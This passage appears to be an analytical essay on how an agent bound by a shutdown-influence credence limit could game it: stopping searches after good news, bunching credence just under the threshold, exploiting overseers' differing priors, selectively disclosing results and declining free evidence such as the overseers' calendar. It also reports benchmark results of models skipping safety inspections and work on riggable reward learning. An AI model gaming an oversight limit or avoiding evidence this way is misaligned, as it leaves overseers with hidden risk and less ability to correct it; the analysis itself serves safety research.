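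If X is harmless, an agent that keeps checking until its credence falls under the limit is certain to get there eventually, after ten checks on average. If X would change the decision, its chance of ever getting there is (2/3)², or 44.4%. Overall, the agent gets permission 94.4% of the time, almost as often as with the specially chosen partial search. No individual check favours either answer, so the agent gains its advantage only by stopping after good news and continuing after bad.

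Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, found this pattern in people. They model a person who gains from a choice but dislikes believing that it harms somebody, and treat the search for information as self-persuasion, with the prosecutor and the judge as two selves of that person. The concave envelope then determines when the person stops searching. In the model, people who act on what they learn stop early if the news is good enough, and otherwise continue until they are almost sure the choice is harmful.

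In the experiment, 496 people at a laboratory in Bonn each chose between two options, one of which would take 4 euros from another participant. They knew that one option, x, had a 35% chance of being harmless. For about half of them, x also paid a bonus of 1.25 euros. Before choosing, they could draw coloured balls for free as evidence about which option was harmless, and a computer showed them the correct posterior probability after every draw. When people had seen more evidence against x than for it, those with the bonus were about 25% less likely to stop drawing at any given point than those without it, and when people had seen more evidence for x, those with the bonus were about 15% more likely to stop.

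People with the bonus chose the option that harmed other participants 32% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimate that the 32% would have been 38% if people with the bonus had searched the way people without it did. Wanting the bonus made people who had it keep looking after bad news, and some learned enough to avoid doing harm.

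So an interest in the answer can make an investigation more thorough, which is a fair objection to treating every motivated search as a threat. But I doubt it helps much here.

The experiment had no safe option, so even people without a bonus did harm if they looked only briefly. An agent under a shutdown-influence limit does have a safe option, because it can always leave the logs alone. An agent with no interest in archiving the logs would leave them alone and change nobody's decision, so the 4.7% chance of a wrong permission comes entirely from the wish to archive them.

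### The same search from the overseers' side

Suppose the overseers start with a 30% credence that the logs contain a marked entry that matters, perhaps because they know that colleagues often leave such marks. The agent reports that it read 527 files and found nothing. The overseers and the agent agree on how likely this partial search was to find such an entry if there was one.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that one person's posterior can be converted into another's using only their two priors, with no further information about the test. For a yes-or-no claim the rule is simplest in odds:

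overseers' new odds = agent's new odds × (overseers' prior odds ÷ agent's prior odds)

The agent's odds fell from 1:9 to 1:19. The same evidence lowers the overseers' odds from 3:7 to about 0.2:1, which is a credence of 17%. By their estimate, the agent is about to do something more than three times as risky as the limit allows. Before the search began, they would have put the chance of a wrong permission at about 14%, the upper bound for overseers who start at 30%. The agent would have had to read 878 files to bring the overseers' credence down to 5%.

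Conservation of expected evidence doesn't rule out this gap, because it applies only to what people expect of their own beliefs. Alonso and Câmara point out that one person's expectation of another's posterior need not equal the other's prior. Before the partial search, the agent expects the overseers' credence to fall from 30% to about 21% on average, while the overseers expect the agent's to rise from 10% to 20%, so each side expects the evidence to move the other toward its own view. An agent with a lower credence than its overseers can therefore run a test that it honestly expects to lower theirs, even though it can't expect the test to lower its own.

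The overseers might also see only the results that the agent chooses to show them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can conceal or misreport results never gains more from a rational receiver, who allows for this possibility, than a sender who must report everything. Whether a sender with this freedom can gain as much depends on the details. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender privately runs a limited number of experiments, which only the sender knows, and discloses whichever results it likes. Under general conditions, it can do as well as if it had to report everything.

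*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and may then run more in secret. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more the sender can run, and the sender could gain by showing only some of the results, the receiver's suspicion reduces the sender's advantage. These results all assume a receiver who reasons correctly about what the sender might be hiding. Overseers who took a selective report at face value could end up much worse off than you would expect from the 14% figure.

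### Bunching just below the limit

An agent that chooses its tests this way will repeatedly do X at a credence just under the 5% limit. If the overseers recorded its credence each time it acted, they would see the values cluster there. The credences of an agent that investigated out of curiosity or caution would be more scattered, with many near zero.

Bunching alone doesn't prove that the agent is gaming the limit. Reading files takes time, and an agent that only wanted to save effort would also stop after 527. The bunching also depends on the agent knowing exactly where the limit is. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver has private information, the best test need not leave the receiver exactly on the borderline. An agent unsure of the exact threshold would also have a reason to aim lower.

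Whatever the agent's motive, the total risk grows faster when the credence for every action is close to the limit. If an agent takes fifty independent actions, each at a credence of 5%, the chance that at least one changes the overseers' decision is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If its tests had left the credence at 1% each time, the chance would be about 39%.

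## Declining evidence that could take a permission away

An agent whose credence is just above the 5% limit has a reason to look for reassuring evidence. If its credence is just below the limit, it already has permission, and more evidence can only take that permission away. An agent that cares only about acting would therefore rather not learn more. This conflicts with the well-known result in decision theory that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average.

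### Why free evidence normally can't hurt

I. J. Good proved the result in a 1967 note, to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, it is hard to say why anyone should base a bet on the second rather than the first. Good argued that people who use more evidence can expect to choose better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds similar arguments in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

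For the proof, suppose the agent must choose one act from a list and can run a free test first. Let f(j, k) be the probability of test result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result.

Value of choosing now = the largest value, over all acts j, of [the sum of f(j, k) over all results k]

Value of testing first = the sum, over all results k, of [the largest value of f(j, k) over all acts j]

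The agent picks one act for all results in the first line and a separate act for each result in the second. Let j* be the best act without the test. The agent can still choose j* after any result, so its best choice after result k contributes at least f(j*, k). Adding these up over all results shows that the second line is at least as large as the first. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

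The step in which the agent "can still choose j*" fails under a shutdown-influence limit. The limit makes the available acts depend on the agent's credence, so a result that pushes the credence above 5% rules out j*. The remaining acts may be worth much less.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same condition for agents that use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Free information can't hurt such an agent if the agent may follow a policy that ignores it, but can if the agent has to act on it. An agent under the shutdown limit has a single credence, but it also has to act on bad news.

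Schwarz's own counterexamples to the theorem differ from the shutdown case. In one of them, you would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel. The summary makes the novel less worth reading. Under the shutdown limit, the act is worth as much to the agent as before, but the agent is no longer allowed to do it.

### The unopened calendar

Suppose the agent is considering action Y: restarting a server tonight and installing an update that its task needs. The restart would take the overseers' monitoring page offline for a few minutes. This matters only if somebody has arranged to review the agent on that page tonight, because the outage would then change their decision about shutting the agent down. The agent's credence that such a review will happen is 4%, so the limit permits Y. The agent could find out for certain, without any effort,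 by checking the overseers' shared calendar.

If the agent opens the calendar, it has a 4% chance of finding a review and losing its permission. Let V be the value of Y to the agent. If the agent cares only about Y, restarting without looking is worth V and looking first is worth 0.96V, so it leaves the calendar closed.

The agent breaks no rule by declining the evidence. Its credence is honest, and its 4% chance of changing the decision is within the 5% cap on wrong permissions. But the overseers face a 4% risk that the agent could have removed by checking freely available evidence.

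Suppose the agent also loses c if it changes the overseers' decision. Restarting without looking is then worth V − 0.04c. As in the search of the log files, the agent wants the full evidence if c is greater than V and avoids it if V is greater than c.

Without the limit, an agent with V greater than c would restart the server whatever the calendar showed, so it would have no reason to avoid looking. Under the limit, looking lowers its expected payoff by 0.04 × (V − c). The limit therefore gives an agent that was indifferent to the evidence a reason to avoid it, even though the restart is no riskier than before. This could hurt the overseers, because an agent that happened to read the calendar might at least have told them about the clash.

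The expected loss from looking also depends on how good the evidence is. If the overseers enter only half of their reviews in the calendar, the agent has a 2% chance of finding one. If it finds none, its credence falls to about 2% and it keeps its permission. For an agent with c equal to zero, the expected loss from looking is then 0.02V, half as much as with a complete calendar.

Vague evidence can make the agent lose its permission far more often. A status light might be amber on every night with a review and on 79% of the other nights. In 1,000 nights, it would be amber on all 40 nights with a review and on about 758 of the other 960. An amber light therefore raises the agent's credence in a review to 40/798, or 5.01%, which is just enough to forbid the restart. An agent that looked at the light would lose its permission on about 80% of nights.

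An agent has much less excuse for refusing to open the calendar than for refusing to look at the light. Suppose it thinks changing the decision is 20 times as bad as Y is good, the ratio at which a 5% limit makes sense. It then gains 0.76V from a complete calendar but less than 0.002V from the light. To find out whether an agent is avoiding evidence, overseers should therefore watch what it does with decisive evidence.

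An agent can also avoid evidence by acting before it arrives. If the overseers will send out their review schedule tomorrow morning, the agent has a reason to restart the server tonight, and would give up as much as 4% of the value of Y to do so. It may also have a reason not to reread its own notes. Good treated a person's existing evidence as a record and consulting that record as another free observation, which, by his theorem, the person should make. Under the limit, this conclusion fails for the same reason as before.

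### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and logistics, came across the same effect in the 1970s. They were using chance-constrained programming, a method that looks for the cheapest plan whose probability of breaking some requirement stays below a set limit. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which information has negative value and perfect information is worth even less than a sample.

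A small invented example has the same pattern. A shop pays 1 dollar for each unit it stocks. Demand will be 100 units with a probability of 96% and 200 units with a probability of 4%, and the shop must keep its chance of running out at or below 5%. Without a forecast, it stocks 100 units and spends 100 dollars. With a perfect forecast, it has to stock 200 units whenever it learns that demand will be high, so it spends 104 dollars on average and the forecast is worth −4 dollars. A weaker forecast detects half of the periods of high demand and never gives a false alarm. With that forecast, the shop stocks 200 units 2% of the time and spends 102 dollars on average, so the forecast is worth −2 dollars.

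The extra 4 dollars ensure that customers never find the shelves empty. But the shop's stated aim is only to spend as little as possible, and it gets no credit for reducing a 4% risk to zero. An agent under the shutdown limit also gets no credit for reducing such a risk to zero.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had pioneered chance-constrained programming, doubted that Blau had found a real dilemma. They objected that he moved from the example to a range of philosophical claims about Bayesian and classical statistics that he only sketched.

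The argument resumed a decade later, when R. Jagannathan replaced the chance constraint with a utility function and showed that the anomaly in the value of information then disappears. Irving LaValle's *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) pointed out that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one, so this result doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) re-examined the exchange and used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

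LaValle's point also applies to the shutdown limit. A designer could replace the limit with a penalty of 20V for changing the overseers' decision. The agent would then prefer to open the calendar, but under this new rule a valuable enough task could outweigh the overseers' control.

The anomaly also disappears if the shop has to meet demand 95% of the time overall, rather than separately after each forecast. It can then ignore any forecast, so information can't hurt it. But the shop could also see a surge coming and knowingly stock too little to meet it.

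### Permission that depends on not knowing

In the calendar case, the agent still restarts the server if it finds no review, but Barrington describes a case in which every possible answer would stop the agent from acting. Ronnie aims a 100-chamber revolver at Amber and knows that exactly one chamber is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

| | The first chamber is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
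|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a small fright |
| Ronnie does not pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, however many others would die. If he knew a different chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he ought not to pull the trigger whichever is true. But he doesn't know, and Barrington stipulates that a 1% risk of killing one person is small enough to round to zero. Suppose 1,000 other people are at risk. Holding back then means 10 expected deaths and pulling the trigger means 0.01, so Ronnie ought to pull it.

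This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you ought to do something given that a claim is true, and also given that it is false, then you ought to do it without knowing which. Barrington accepts the violation and thinks it has a good explanation. Learning the answer would either bring in the duty or take away the benefit, and either change would remove something Ronnie needs in order to act. While he is uncertain, the risk is too small to trigger the duty, but the benefit still counts.

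Critics might reply that anyone who breaks the principle can be led into choices certain to leave them worse off. Barrington answers that this objection relies on judging acts only by their outcomes. Someone with an absolute duty believes that the act with the best outcome is sometimes wrong, so they can pass up a better outcome without failing by their own standards. Barrington adds that, on plausible assumptions, an absolutist who kept the sure-thing principle would have to give up transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

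This seems a fair defence of what Ronnie does while he is uncertain, but it doesn't address whether he should stay uncertain. If he could look into the first chamber without any effort, he would then not pull the trigger whatever he saw, and the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.01 to 10. He therefore has a strong, unselfish reason to refuse to look. An agent under a shutdown limit could likewise avoid evidence out of concern for the people it works for.

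In a shutdown version, the agent might have a 1% credence that a disk is failing. If it is, restarting the server tonight would save 40 hours of work, but it would also clear a warning that would have led the overseers to shut the agent down. If the disk is sound, the restart wastes 10 minutes. The limit permits the restart, which saves 24 minutes on average and wastes about 10. But after a disk check that took no time, the agent would never restart the server, because the restart would be forbidden if the disk were failing and pointless if it were sound. The agent would lose about 14 minutes on average by running the check, so it prefers not to run it.

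Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of duty can avoid such results. Holly Smith contended in 2014 that theories in which duties depend on beliefs can't correctly determine when somebody ought to gather more information. Lee-Stronach replies in *Duty and Ignorance* that they can if they use decision theory to evaluate how much the information matters morally. An agent that evaluated information this way might have a duty to look, but the shutdown limit alone doesn't include that duty.

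### Whether current models look before they act

People sometimes avoid inconvenient facts. In economic experiments, participants have used uncertainty about how a choice affects others as an excuse for choosing selfishly. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SAFE to test whether AI models do the same.

Each of its 900 scenarios puts the model in charge of launching a system in healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. The model can inspect safety evidence first or skip it and launch. If it inspects, it sees a finding and decides whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150 and halting earns nothing. Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how serious it would be, how many points were deducted for inspecting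 and how the scenario presented the evidence. Four models each went through every scenario five times.

| Model | Inspected overall | Inspected when the possible problem was negligible / highly serious | Inspected when a problem had a 10% / 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% / 89% | 40% / 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% / near 100% | 60% / 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% / 98% | 60% / 81% |
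| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% / near 100% | near 100% / near 100% |

The seriousness of a problem affected the models' choices much more than its probability did. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%, before the deduction for inspecting. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore often skip the inspection at 10% and inspect at 70%. In their written reasons, the models nearly always compared expected values, but their choices didn't follow the probabilities closely. It is therefore doubtful that they would respond to a probability limit as precisely as the agent with the calendar does.

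Models inspected the evidence less often when doing so lost them more points, except Opus 4.8, which still inspected almost every time. In a separate condition, the model read that asking for the evidence would trigger a mandatory review and might get the project cancelled. As in the calendar case, inspecting could take away the model's chance to act. Yet GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 inspected nearly every time, and o3 inspected more often than it did when inspecting lost it points.

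Tafveez ran a second experiment on 50 scenarios to separate the cost of getting evidence from the duties that come with knowing it. When inspection was free and created no duty, all four models inspected every time. Adding a 60-point cost reduced inspection to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3.

With no penalty for inspection again, Tafveez added a duty to fix any problem found and a warning that this might delay or cancel the launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still inspected every time, but the rate fell to 90% for Sonnet 4.6 and 40% for o3. When Tafveez removed the mention of cancellation but kept the duty, the rates recovered to 96% and 86%. Most of the drop therefore came from the threat to the launch, and a smaller part from the duty itself. When inspection carried a 60-point penalty, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often. Tafveez suggests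 that the wording may have made inspection seem like part of the procedure rather than a free choice.

The fall to 40% for o3 is the result closest to the calendar case, because the model often declined free evidence when looking at it might prevent the launch. But in the main benchmark, o3 inspected more under the threat of a mandatory review. The two experiments used different wording and different comparisons, so it is hard to say how general o3's avoidance is.

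A third set of tests changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped inspection. Removing the cost led the models to inspect in 91% to 100% of these cases. Raising the probability of a problem to 70% led three models to inspect in only 9% to 30% of cases, but Opus 4.8 in 66%. Removing the duty to fix problems changed the decision in none of GPT-5.5's 23 cases and 8% of Sonnet 4.6's, but 64% of o3's. Tafveez chose these cases because the change might matter in them, so the figures don't show how often each feature matters in general.

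A second AI system labelled none of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence as deliberate ignorance. This is weak evidence that they had no such motive, because the labelling rules gave priority to expected-value reasoning whenever an explanation contained a comparison, and every scenario supplied numbers to compare. The explanations also left out things that affected the choice. In selected borderline cases, 48% to 80% of decisions changed when scattered records were replaced with a named report that the model could search for, but the models mentioned the replacement in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations.

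When models did look and the finding called for a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. This is mildly encouraging for a shutdown limit, since it suggests that the main difficulty may be getting an agent to look. But SAFE concerned product launches, not shutdown, and it offered inspection as an explicit option in a single exchange. None of the models was under a limit on its own credence.

### Other reasons for missing evidence

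An agent can also fail to find or use unwelcome evidence without a motive to avoid it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a classic psychology puzzle in which the model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes new triples to test. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it, and models that tested more contradictory triples tended to find the rule more often. Instructions borrowed from research on people, such as telling the model to try an opposite example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The models gained nothing by keeping a wrong guess, so their choice of tests looks like a habit.

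The same habit could affect a shutdown limit. An agent that starts by guessing that its restart is harmless may run only the checks that would look reassuring whether or not the guess is right. If it overestimates how much those checks prove, its credence that the restart is harmful could end up too low.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models small invented document collections to search. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found evidence for the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often than when the user made no suggestion, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The search tool matched keywords, so searching for the suggested name would mostly return documents about that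 name, whether or not the search was meant to confirm the suggestion.

Telling the models to look for contrary evidence helped several of them, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened contrary documents 7 points more often. Requiring an agent to look for such evidence would do little if the agent misjudges what it finds.

Agents also ignore evidence that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the working environments of coding and office agents. On one benchmark, the agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on another benchmark, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would display the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. Nothing about the solution threatened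 the agents' goals, so that can't be why they ignored it.

An agent that leaves the overseers' calendar closed may therefore be protecting its permission, saving effort or not thinking to look. To tell these apart, an experimenter could show the calendar by default and let the agent give up a small part of the restart's value to keep it hidden. An agent that was saving effort or hadn't thought to look would have no reason to give anything up. The agent that cares only about restarting the server would give up as much as 4% of the restart's value when its credence was 4%. At a credence of 6%, it needs good news to get permission, so it would give up some of the value to see the calendar instead.

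## Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In every example so far, the agent believed what its evidence supported, even when it had chosen that evidence to suit itself. Many learning systems follow a looser rule. For example, a designer might tell an agent to accept whatever an expert says about some question. If the agent can choose the expert, it may be able to decide the answer rather than learn it.

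*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such rules for agents that learn their own goals. The goal is a reward function, which scores everything that might happen. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often have the agent learn one from people. But an agent already trying to score highly while it learns will gain from feedback that points to an easy goal. One of its examples is an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and has a reason to give the password away, because the algorithm benefits when the user types the right one.

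An agent under a shutdown-influence limit learns a credence instead of a goal, but it gains in a similar way from a low credence.

### Histories, policies and environments

The theory describes an agent that acts for a fixed number of turns. On each turn it takes an action and receives an observation. Its history is the list of actions and observations so far, and a complete history is the list for all the turns.

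A policy gives the probability of each action after every history. An environment gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. Together they determine how likely any history is:

P(history given policy and environment) = the product, over all turns, of P(action given the history so far) × P(observation given the history so far and the action)

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. The probabilities of its own actions cancel out of that calculation, so the agent learns nothing about the environment from its choices alone.

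A learning process is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the possible reward functions. The definition is very loose. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), an informal introduction to the theory, gives the example of an AI that writes a goal on the ground and then adopts whatever it finds written there. This counts as a learning process, although hardly anyone would say the AI had learned something.

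The agent wants a high score on whichever reward function it ends up with:

value of a policy = the sum, over complete histories, of P(history given the policy) × [the sum, over reward functions, of P(reward function given the history) × its score for that history]

The agent's actions matter twice in this formula. They affect what happens, and they also affect which reward function scores it.

### The child who asks a parent

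The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer decides the career. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
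|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the environment. The formal test is whether we can attach probabilities for the reward functions to each environment so that

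P(reward function given history) = the sum, over environments, of P(reward function given environment) × P(environment given history)

We can do this when the parents agree. We attach the banker reward function to the environment in which both would say "banker", and the doctor reward function to the one in which both would say "doctor". The child then learns only which environment it is in when it asks either parent.

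A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same under every policy. The expected reward function is the average of the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. This must hold from every history onwards as well as from the start. With only two reward functions, this means the child can't change its average probability of ending up with the banker reward function.

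If all four combinations are equally likely, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, as shown by the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother hears "banker" and becomes certain of the banker reward function. The formula above gives that certainty only if the banker reward function has a probability of 1 in this environment. But a child who asks the father becomes equally certain of the doctor reward function, which would also need a probability of 1 in the same environment, and they cannot both have it.

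The child who knows that the parents disagree isn't learning anything. It chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

An unriggable learning process is both Bayesian and independent of the agent's policy. It is easy to have either property without the other. Suppose the child with disagreeing parents is 50% sure of banking until it asks. Its probability then doesn't depend on its plans, but a child on the way to its mother knows that 50% is about to become 100%, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Suppose instead that a child who plans to ask its mother is already 100% sure of banking, and one who plans to ask its father is 0% sure. Conservation now holds, but the probability depends on the plan. When the process is unriggable, the agent has a definite expected reward function at every point in its history, and this expected reward function is a martingale.

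Rules that sound careful can also be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. Its rule is to work out which guard is truthful, ask that guard, and accept the answer. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", but death is easier to provide. It can stop investigating just before it becomes certain, or use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

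A cruder rule, which picks a guard at random and immediately accepts what the guard says, is a proper learning process. If the guard says "cake", the AI learns that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard lies and people prefer death. This is a fact about the world, though probably not the one the designers wanted the AI to learn.

### When the average stays the same

Unriggable learning still allows some strange behaviour. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays white and scores if white wins, and on tails it plays black and scores if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it scores if its opponent wins.

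The agent has a 50% chance of each reward function whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The change doesn't show up in the average because two large effects cancel out. Swapping lowers the probability that the agent wants white to win from 100% to zero if the coin lands heads, and raises it from zero to 100% if the coin lands tails. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceability is like requiring that a treatment affect nobody, while unriggability is like requiring only that its average effect be zero.

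Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had described the same problem using an agent that was 50% sure it should bake cakes and 50% sure it should cause deaths. The agent could produce three of one but only one of the other, and would learn which was easier before acting. If it learned nothing about morality, it would produce three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If it asked a source that would truthfully say that the harder option was right, it would produce one of the harder one, for a value of 1, so it preferred not to ask.

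Asking would have left the agent's overall probability that cake was right at 50%, but it would have changed that probability given whether cake was easy or hard to make. Armstrong therefore proposed that conservation should hold given any fact. The chess agent fails this stricter test because its choice to swap changes the goal it will have given the result of the coin flip.

An unriggable process that is influenceable also tends to be fragile. According to *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), the parent example is unriggable only if the child thinks that "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. If the child finds the mother's diary, those probabilities will probably no longer match. Suppose that after reading it, the child thinks the mother has an 80% chance of saying "banker" and the father still has a 50% chance. The child can now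 raise its chance of becoming a banker by asking the mother. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the child would have learned equally about both parents' answers from the diary, and its choice of whom to ask would still have made no difference.

### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the probability of each reward function is an average over environments, weighted by the agent's posterior. By conservation of expected evidence, the expected posterior over environments equals the current one under any policy, so the expected probability of each reward function is also the same under any policy.

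The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same probability to each observation and the same expected reward function after each complete history. An agent would therefore have the same optimal behaviour under both. In the case where all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the new process attaches these reward functions to the environments:

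| What the parents would say | Reward function in the new process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor |
| One "banker", the other "doctor" | 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 3/2 × doctor − 1/2 × banker |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first two rows is the banker reward function, as in the original process. The weights aren't unique, since attaching twice the banker function to the first row, zero to the second and twice the doctor function to the third works equally well.

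*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version with ordinary probabilities. A ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. Since the child hears only one answer, it can't distinguish this world from one in which the parents have independent opinions. But in the world with the ghost, the child learns a fact that was settled in advance.

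The equivalence can require environments that could not exist. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and both answers are then revealed. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so no assignment of reward functions to those four will work. The construction therefore has to add twelve "impossible" environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

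The paper also shows that an agent that maximises value under an unriggable process never "sacrifices reward with certainty". An agent does this if it chooses a policy when another is available whose worst outcome is better than the chosen policy's best outcome, according to every reward function it might learn.

To prove this, suppose one policy beats another in this way. For each reward function, we can pick a pass mark below every score the better policy could get and above every score the worse one could get. If a history leaves the agent unsure between several reward functions, we average their pass marks, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The better policy still scores above this average and the worse one below it. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is the same under both policies, so the expected pass mark is too. The better policy's value is above this expected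 pass mark and the worse policy's value is below it, so the agent won't choose the worse one.

A riggable process provides no such protection. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother rather than the father lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because it then becomes a banker and scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would make it a doctor with a score of 1.

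That example depends on the particular payoffs. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. For the proof, they find a point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions, and then relabel these as follows:

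| | Score if the agent takes a | Score if the agent takes b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function it expects to learn after a | 1 | 2 |
| Reward function it expects to learn after b | −1 | 0 |

The agent scores 1 for taking a and 0 for taking b, so it takes a, even though b would have scored one more than a under either reward function.

### The gridworld runs

To illustrate these problems, Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies on one side of the starting square and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and an agent that visits neither stays split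 50–50 between the two functions.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates how much each move is worth. The experimenters did 1,000 separate runs for each setup. For comparison, another agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and the agent could not change that answer. The experimenters also treated the mother's answer as the correct one when they calculated each agent's real score.

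| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its real score | The comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
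| They agree, either answer equally likely | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but the rule gives it the banker reward function only if it hears her say it, so it wastes four steps asking. In the second case, it knows that asking would commit it to being a doctor, so it doesn't ask. It stays split between the two careers and counts the money at half its value.

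The third case is unriggable, and the agent's mistake is harder to see. It visits the father because he is closer, and whenever the parents disagree it gets only the penalty for its steps. It still values asking the father above going straight for the money, which would be worth 4.9, because a definite answer lets it collect the full reward for one career. A coin flip would serve it just as well. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes this problem as agents randomising their preferences as an artificial kind of learning, when the real learning process is slow or incomplete.

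The scores follow from simple arithmetic, so the runs mainly confirm that an ordinary training method finds these policies. The figure of 2.45 also depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been correct, the standard agent would have done nothing wrong. The theory can show that an agent's choice of informant matters, but people have to decide which informant is right.

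### Objections to the two conditions

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that this mathematical approach is probably a dead end. The commenter imagines a learning process that always settles on a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable, because nothing the agent does can change the result. But the agent has a strong reason to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling.

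The example is correct, and it shows that "uninfluenceable" is a misleading name if people take it to mean the agent won't influence anybody. It is less damaging to the theory, which deals with how an agent learns and leaves open what it should learn. *Learning and manipulating learning* says this too, and treats how an agent learns as the question to settle first. Another commenter thought an agent that doesn't want to manipulate the process would be better than a process that can't be manipulated.

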